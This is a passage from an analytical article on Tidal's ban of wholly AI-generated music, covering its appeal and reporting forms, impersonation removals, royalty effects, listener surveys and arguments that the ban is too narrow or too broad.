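No distributor filters the music or fills in the metadata here, so Tidal has to rely on the uploader's word and the detector. But Tidal deals with the musician directly, so it could explain a rejection on the upload page and ask for evidence at once. Tidal hasn't announced such a step, and the reports don't mention whether repeated AI uploads would put an account at risk.

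### The appeal form

Tidal has had an appeal route since June, although Boles wrote on the day of the announcement that no report had described one. On the August version of its help page, Tidal addresses it to artists and distributors. They open the support form and make three choices:

1. "I need help with a copyright or trademark violation or AI tagging"
2. "I want to file an AI flag review"
3. "This track was wrongly tagged as AI"

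The appeal route and its condition that the artist "did not use AI to create the recording" both seem to have remained in place after the November change. GeekRadar wrote on 25 November that the current support page still let artists challenge a mistaken flag on a recording made without AI.

A band that used AI only to mix its album can probably meet this condition, because mixing is arguably not creating. A woman who sang over a Suno backing cannot, although Tidal allows her track. If the detector flags it, she can either falsely claim that she used no AI or explain what she did and hope that Tidal accepts her appeal despite the condition. Detectors are also more likely to misjudge recordings like hers, so the condition excludes some of the musicians most likely to need an appeal. Tidal could fix this by inviting appeals from anyone whose recording is not wholly AI-generated.

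Tidal wrote the form for mistaken tags, so it fits "Mill Town" much better than "Salt Road". If Tidal rejects "Salt Road" on arrival, the song never gets a tag and has no page on the service to link to. Its maker can still choose "wrongly tagged as AI", even though the song was rejected rather than tagged.

On the August page, Tidal also doesn't give a deadline for appeals, a time by which it will answer, or whether an appeal delays action against the track. These omissions were minor when a mistake led to a badge and some lost royalties. If an appeal doesn't suspend deletion, a musician whose track was wrongly flagged could miss the Christmas season on Tidal while waiting for an answer.

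The page also doesn't cover restoring a deleted track. "Delete" might mean that Tidal hides the recording from listeners but keeps the file, in which case it could restore the track quickly. If Tidal erases the file, the distributor will have to deliver it again, and the same detector will probably reject it again unless Tidal has recorded the successful appeal. A musician who wins an appeal may also want the royalties withheld since July, but the page doesn't cover those either.

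Musicians whose track was tagged by mistake are better off appealing before 9 December, while it is still online and the appeal form still applies to their case.

Appeals from people who did generate their tracks with AI could easily outnumber justified ones. At the lowest error rate Ircam Amplify claims, the detector would wrongly flag 80,000 tracks. If musicians appealed against one in ten of those flags, Tidal would receive 8,000 justified appeals. If uploaders also appealed against just one in a thousand of the 27 million tags, almost all of those 27,000 appeals would be unjustified. Both appeal rates are invented for illustration.

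Reviewers would need evidence from outside the audio to tell fully AI-generated music from AI-assisted music. By August, Tidal had dropped its June offer to consider "additional information about the creation process", though the later page does not rule out such evidence.

### Reporting a track that Tidal has missed

Listeners can use the same form to report a recording. They make the same first two choices, then select "This track wasn't tagged as AI but should be".

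In August, a successful report led to a tag and the loss of royalties. If Tidal keeps the form, a report could lead to deletion after 9 December, which would give anyone with a grudge against a musician more reason to file one. Tidal doesn't ask for evidence on the page or explain what it does with a report. If it only runs the detector again, it will usually get the same result. If someone at Tidal considers other evidence, reports could catch tracks that the detector misses, but they could also do harm if Tidal gave weight to a listener's impression of how a track sounds.

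### Tracks that impersonate artists

Tidal was already removing some AI-generated tracks under a separate rule that took effect on 15 July. Gervino wrote in June that Tidal was introducing automatic tools to remove releases that impersonate an artist or group "immediately and on an ongoing basis". The Next Web (2026) also reported that the removals would be automated. Tidal also refused AI-generated music that exploits someone's "music, name or likeness" or deceives listeners, according to the policy wording quoted by Music Business Worldwide.

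Tidal's published figure covers only suspected impersonation of artists' names. If the removals began on 15 July, the 65,000 made by 24 November average nearly 500 a day. Tidal expects to reject more tracks than that in a single day under the new ban.

Software can compare the artist name on a delivered track with the names of known artists, but a match doesn't prove impersonation. Two real bands can share a name, and a distributor can attach a song to the wrong profile by accident. GeekRadar notes that recordings made by people can also carry a wrong credit. The two options for appeals and reports on the August page are for AI tags, so a musician whose track Tidal removed over a name would have to find another way to complain.

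The ban makes the impersonation rule largely redundant for wholly AI-generated tracks, because Tidal will remove them whoever they imitate. The harder case is a person who sings a new song with a real band and uses AI to turn the vocal into a famous singer's voice. That recording is AI-assisted, so neither the ban nor the impersonation rule applies, since the impersonation rule, like the fraud rule, covers only wholly AI-generated recordings when read literally. Tidal would have to rely on its general terms or its content guidelines to remove the track, or wait for the singer to complain.

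## Do Tidal's reasons support a ban on wholly AI-generated music only?

Tidal gave four reasons for the ban in November. It said wholly AI-generated tracks make human artists harder to find, divert streams and royalties, help impersonators and have almost no listeners. But Tidal had already labelled these tracks, stopped their royalties and let subscribers switch them off, so none of these reasons justifies deleting them without a further premise.

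| Tidal's claim | What else must be true to justify deletion |
|---|---|
| AI tracks bury human artists | Listeners see them in place of human music, and hiding them would not be enough |
| They divert streams and royalties | They still cost artists money although Tidal no longer pays for them |
| They help impersonators | Tidal's separate rule against impersonation misses many cases |
| Almost nobody plays them | A track without listeners should lose its place in the catalogue |

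### Whether AI tracks bury human artists

In its statement, which Giella quoted, Tidal promised musicians that their work "won't be buried under tracks no one asked for". AI tracks can bury human music only if listeners come across them, perhaps in search results, recommendations or lists of new releases.

Tidal has not published how often it showed tagged tracks to listeners, but 96% of those tracks had no plays in three months. A recommended track that plays automatically usually counts as a play unless the listener skips it quickly, so Tidal can rarely have queued tagged tracks automatically. They could still have crowded search results, where people scroll past tracks without playing them.

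The claim is most plausible for new releases. AI tracks make up only 6.3% of the catalogue but 43% of recent deliveries, and on 6 November they outnumbered all other deliveries. A musician's single released that day could easily have been overlooked in any list sorted by date.

Tidal could have kept AI tracks out of such lists without deleting them, much as Deezer keeps them out of recommendations. Tidal's setting protected only subscribers who found it and turned it on. Making it the default and extending it to search would have solved most of the problem and still let people who wanted AI music find it.

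### Royalties that Tidal had already stopped

Several artists' groups made the royalty argument months before the ban, writing in "Say No To Suno", a February 2026 open letter quoted by Michigan Public, that AI content "dilutes the royalty pools of legitimate artists". The Fader suggested in June that merely hosting AI music might reduce artists' listens and earnings under the pro rata model.

Dilution is a good reason to stop paying for AI tracks, which Tidal did in July. Deleting a track that earns nothing puts no money back into the royalty pool. An AI track that isn't tagged can still earn royalties, but the ban relies on the same detector as the tags, so Tidal usually won't delete that track either.

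Unpaid AI tracks can still take plays from human artists. In the earlier example of a $1 million pool and 100 million plays, suppose 5 million plays move to AI tracks. If Tidal leaves these plays out of the calculation, human artists still share the whole $1 million, now over 95 million plays. An artist whose plays fall by the same 5% as everyone else's, from 1 million to 950,000, still receives $10,000. But an artist whom the AI tracks imitate might fall to 800,000 plays and receive about $8,400.

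Under this system, listening to AI music does not reduce what human artists earn as a group, though particular artists can earn less. Tidal does not appear to have explained whether it calculates royalties this way. If it counts plays of AI music but pays nobody for them, every artist earns a little less, and Tidal could fix that by changing the calculation.

People may also listen to little wholly AI-generated music. According to Deezer figures that Boles cites, it accounts for 1% to 3% of streams there, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. At 85%, genuine listening to this music would be only 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*, likewise reported that AI tracks made up more than half of Deezer's daily uploads but had little effect on streams. Tidal has not published its own share.

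### What the ban adds against impersonators

Tidal relied on artists' names to make about 65,000 removals for suspected impersonation, so a track that copies someone's sound under an invented name could escape removal.

In March, the singer SZA raised a related problem, asking in an interview quoted by Michigan Public why she was hearing AI covers of Olivia Dean's songs when Dean "can't even collect the streams". A check on artists' names would miss such a cover if the uploader used a new name. The ban would help artists like Dean by catching the cover if AI had generated all the audio and the detector recognised it.

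But this reason covers only part of what Tidal is deleting. The 65,000 removals equal about 0.24% of the number of tagged tracks, and a generated song under an invented name doesn't have to imitate anyone. The ban also doesn't cover a cloned voice singing over a real band. A rule against unauthorised imitation, however the uploader made the track, would fit this concern better.

### The tracks nobody plays, and the million that somebody does

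Andersen argued that the ban would please artists and listeners because 96% of AI-generated songs have no plays. That figure is good evidence that listeners will lose nothing from most of the deletions, but not that the tracks were doing harm.

Some of these tracks had little time to find an audience, but this makes little difference to the result. At 80,000 to 85,000 a day, 7.2 to 7.7 million of the 27 million tagged tracks would have arrived during the previous 90 days. Even if none of these had been played, more than 94% of the older tagged tracks would also have gone unplayed.

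Human songs can also go unheard for months, and Tidal anticipated that objection. In a passage Landymore quotes, it agreed that artists should have time to build an audience, but said that "at this scale" AI tracks bury the music its subscribers want. That reply relies on the claim about burial, so the lack of plays isn't a separate reason for the ban. Tidal also hasn't published the share of untagged tracks with no plays, which would help readers judge how unusual 96% is.

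The 96% is a share of tracks, not listeners, and a few AI songs can reach many people. The 57% of people Deezer found with such songs in their playlists were, as Wendel explains, new subscribers from other services. They may not be typical of all streaming users, but they show that some AI songs can have a large audience even when an enormous number of others go unplayed.

On Tidal, the remaining 4% comes to about 1.1 million tracks. Bots may have played some of them, and people probably chose to play others. Deezer's six-month rule would not remove tracks like these, and a lack of plays cannot justify deleting them.

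### Storage, uploads and a promise about the catalogue

Deletion saves Tidal some money. Boles points to the cost of storing, indexing and recommending tens of millions of files that hardly anyone plays, and Houghton calls them wasted server space. The storage itself is probably cheap. A three-minute song in lossless quality takes up roughly 20 megabytes, so 27 million would need about 540 terabytes. At two cents per gigabyte a month, a plausible price for cloud storage, one copy of each would cost about $11,000 a month. Extra copies and formats could multiply that several times, but it still wouldn't be a large expense for a company like Block.

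The ban may not reduce uploads much either. In June, Hypebot's *TIDAL Moves Streaming's AI Debate From Ethics to Economics* (2026) described the loss of royalties as a way to remove the financial incentive for mass uploading. Five months later, Hawkins's *Tidal Just Went Further Than Spotify Ever Has On AI-Generated Music* (2026) observed that losing royalties had done little to slow submissions. Tidal's small size may explain this. People who send a track to Spotify through a distributor can usually include Tidal at no extra cost, so losing Tidal's royalties gives them no reason to stop. Being banned from Tidal may not stop them either, unless distributors start to filter out wholly AI-generated tracks.

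Deleting wholly AI-generated music, unlike labelling or filtering it, also lets Tidal make a promise about its whole catalogue. Houghton sees the ban as a bet that human-only music will set Tidal apart from its competitors. But Tidal can't honestly promise human-only music while it accepts Suno songs with one human part. It can promise only that it removes every recording it identifies as entirely AI-made.

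### What listeners say they want

In its June letter, Tidal wrote that many subscribers had asked not to be "exposed to" wholly AI-generated music, but it gave no number. The share of subscribers who later switched AI music off would be a better measure because it reflects what they did. Tidal does not appear to have published that figure, so the best evidence comes from surveys of other people.

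Deezer and Ipsos ran their survey in 2025 and 2026, as Deezer (2025) and Wendel report. YouGov carried out the research in Koda's *Nordic Digital Music Survey 2026* for three organisations representing songwriters and composers. Conjointly's *Nearly half of Australians would enjoy a song less* (2026) reports how people thought they would react to learning that AI had helped make a song they liked.

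| Survey | Sample | What people wanted or expected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer and Ipsos, 2025 | Streaming users among 9,000 people | To filter out 100% AI-generated music | 45% |
| Deezer and Ipsos, 2026 | 6,672 streaming users | To filter out 100% AI-generated music | 41% |
| Deezer and Ipsos, 2026 | 6,672 streaming users | To listen to it at least once, out of curiosity | 61% |
| Nordic survey, 2026 | 4,033 people aged 12 to 65 | Clear labels on AI-generated music | 77% |
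| Nordic survey, 2026 | 4,033 people aged 12 to 65 | The option to filter it out of recommendations and playlists | 74% |
| Nordic survey, 2026 | 4,033 people aged 12 to 65 | A subscription with only human-made music | 54% |
| Conjointly, March 2026 | 1,351 Australian adults | To enjoy a song less after learning that AI was involved | 46% |

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap between the 41% and 74% who want a filter. Deezer's 41% would like to filter the music out themselves, while the Nordic 74% want the option, including people who might never use it. Like Deezer, the organisations behind the Nordic survey have an interest in the subject, since they represent people who compete with AI music.

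None of these results measures support for deletion. The closest result is that 54% would prefer a human-only subscription, but Interspace Music reports that only 21% would pay more for one. Tidal's ban also wouldn't give those listeners exactly what they want, because it leaves AI-assisted music on the service.

Opinion seems to be turning against AI music. The research company Luminate found that net interest in it fell from -13% to -20% between May and November 2025, according to Michigan Public. These figures cover both partial and full use of AI, though people viewed full use more negatively. About a third of people were indifferent.

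People can react quite differently to an actual song. In three studies at the University of Dayton, Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe found that 88% of consumers preferred human-made music in the abstract. But after listening to an AI-generated song for less than a minute, they rated it as highly when it was labelled AI-generated as when it was labelled human-made. They were still 15% to 25% less willing to endorse AI music they had enjoyed. So survey answers may partly reflect what people want to be seen supporting, and some people who favour a ban might enjoy the tracks it removes.

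The surveys strongly support labels and give reasonable support for a filter that people can turn on. Tidal already had both for wholly AI-generated music.

### The case for drawing the line at "wholly"

Tidal defends this threshold mainly on the grounds that it limits false positives, an explanation that Mixdown's *Tidal will stop paying royalties on 100% AI-generated music from July 15* repeats. This is a sensible reason for caution if Tidal requires a detection score high enough to avoid flagging mixed recordings.

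The threshold also lets musicians use AI as an instrument, which is consistent with Tidal's support in June for the freedom to create with AI tools. Discussing Bandcamp's ban, the law firm CMS similarly suggested that AI may simply become another tool for artists.

Tidal has cited both detection and artistic freedom without explaining which matters more. If the problem is detection, Tidal should move the line as detectors improve, as it promised in June, but better detectors would not be a reason to move it if the aim is to protect artistic freedom.

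A third reason is simplicity. If Tidal bans only "wholly" AI-generated music, it doesn't have to decide how much AI is too much, as it would if it banned "substantially" AI-generated music. It still has to decide what counts as a component, though, so the rule isn't a simple yes-or-no test.

There is also a practical argument for banning only wholly AI-generated music, though Tidal has not made it. Tidal mainly complains about volume, and human work takes time. If a singer needs fifteen minutes to record a vocal over each generated backing, she can finish at most 32 songs in an eight-hour day. Someone who generates complete tracks with a script could release thousands. Whether a track is wholly generated is therefore a rough test for mass production. A script could get around it by adding a drum loop, and the test treats a person who spends a month on one generated song the same as a bulk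 uploader.

### The objection that the ban is too narrow

The Reddit user's question about music that is 95% AI-generated applies to the ban as much as it did to the June policy. The artists' groups behind "Say No To Suno" raise objections that go well beyond such loopholes. They say AI music shrinks artists' royalties and derives from those artists' own work. Both objections still apply when a human adds a guitar part to a Suno song. In one respect, the mixed track is worse for these artists than a wholly AI-generated one, because it can still earn royalties on Tidal.

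Some musicians object to the companies that make AI music generators. Catlin (2026), in *A Major Music Streaming Service Announces Sweeping AI Music Ban*, reports that SZA attacked other musicians who support Suno after finding that it had trained on her music, and that Elvis Presley's estate has sued the company. Both complaints predate Tidal's ban. Anyone who thinks Suno built its model unfairly has little reason to accept its output just because someone sings over it.

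Tidal's answer is its June promise to go further when detection improves. That is a reasonable reply to the complaint about a track that is 95% AI-generated, but it doesn't address the complaint about training, because Tidal's definition does not depend on how an AI company obtained its training data.

### The objection that the ban is too broad

Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, uses Suno to turn her words into R&B songs, which she releases through an AI avatar called Xania Monet. Michigan Public describes Monet as a self-disclosed AI project that has reached the Billboard charts. If Suno generates all the audio, and Tidal considers only the audio when judging whether a song is wholly AI-generated, the ban covers these recordings.

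Tidal's four reasons fit Jones's work poorly. People evidently listen to it, and she discloses her use of AI. Monet is an invented character rather than a copy of a named singer, and the songs earn no royalties once Tidal tags them. They might still take attention from other R&B artists, but any popular new singer would do the same.

Some people also make AI-generated music to raise questions about authorship. The Velvet Sundown eventually described itself as an "artistic provocation", according to Michigan Public (2025). The band is a weak example of honest AI music because it admitted using AI only after attracting attention. But another artist could pursue the same idea without misleading anyone by disclosing the use of AI from the start, and Tidal would still delete the music.

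Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, defends keeping AI music that listeners choose. He argued in an interview that such music "brings value to the user" and should therefore earn money (Terroy, 2026, *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand*). He also said listeners replay AI songs they like but feel much less attached to the artists behind them. His position conflicts with both of Tidal's policies this year.

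A standard based on human intervention would protect some of this work. In *When the Studio Lets the Algorithm In*, Hayward (2026) quotes the composer John Supko, who argues for treating AI as a tool that needs "extensive – and iterative – human intervention". Someone who rewrites and regenerates a song for weeks might meet that standard, but Tidal would ban the song if all its audio came from AI. Tidal would also allow a prompt-only track with a single added note played by a person, even though it would fail Supko's standard.

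Suno does not appear to have responded publicly to the ban. Tidal has not explained why it should delete labelled, non-deceptive music that people choose to play. It said that tagging and ending royalties were not enough, but it was referring to the problem as a whole. Those measures may have been enough for a song like those by Jones.

Tidal could reply that a private service may choose what it offers, just as a jazz station may decline to play pop. Jones can release her music elsewhere, and her listeners can follow her there. This is a good defence of a ban by one small service, but it would be much weaker if the larger services also banned this music, as Andersen has urged, because Jones would have few places left to release it.
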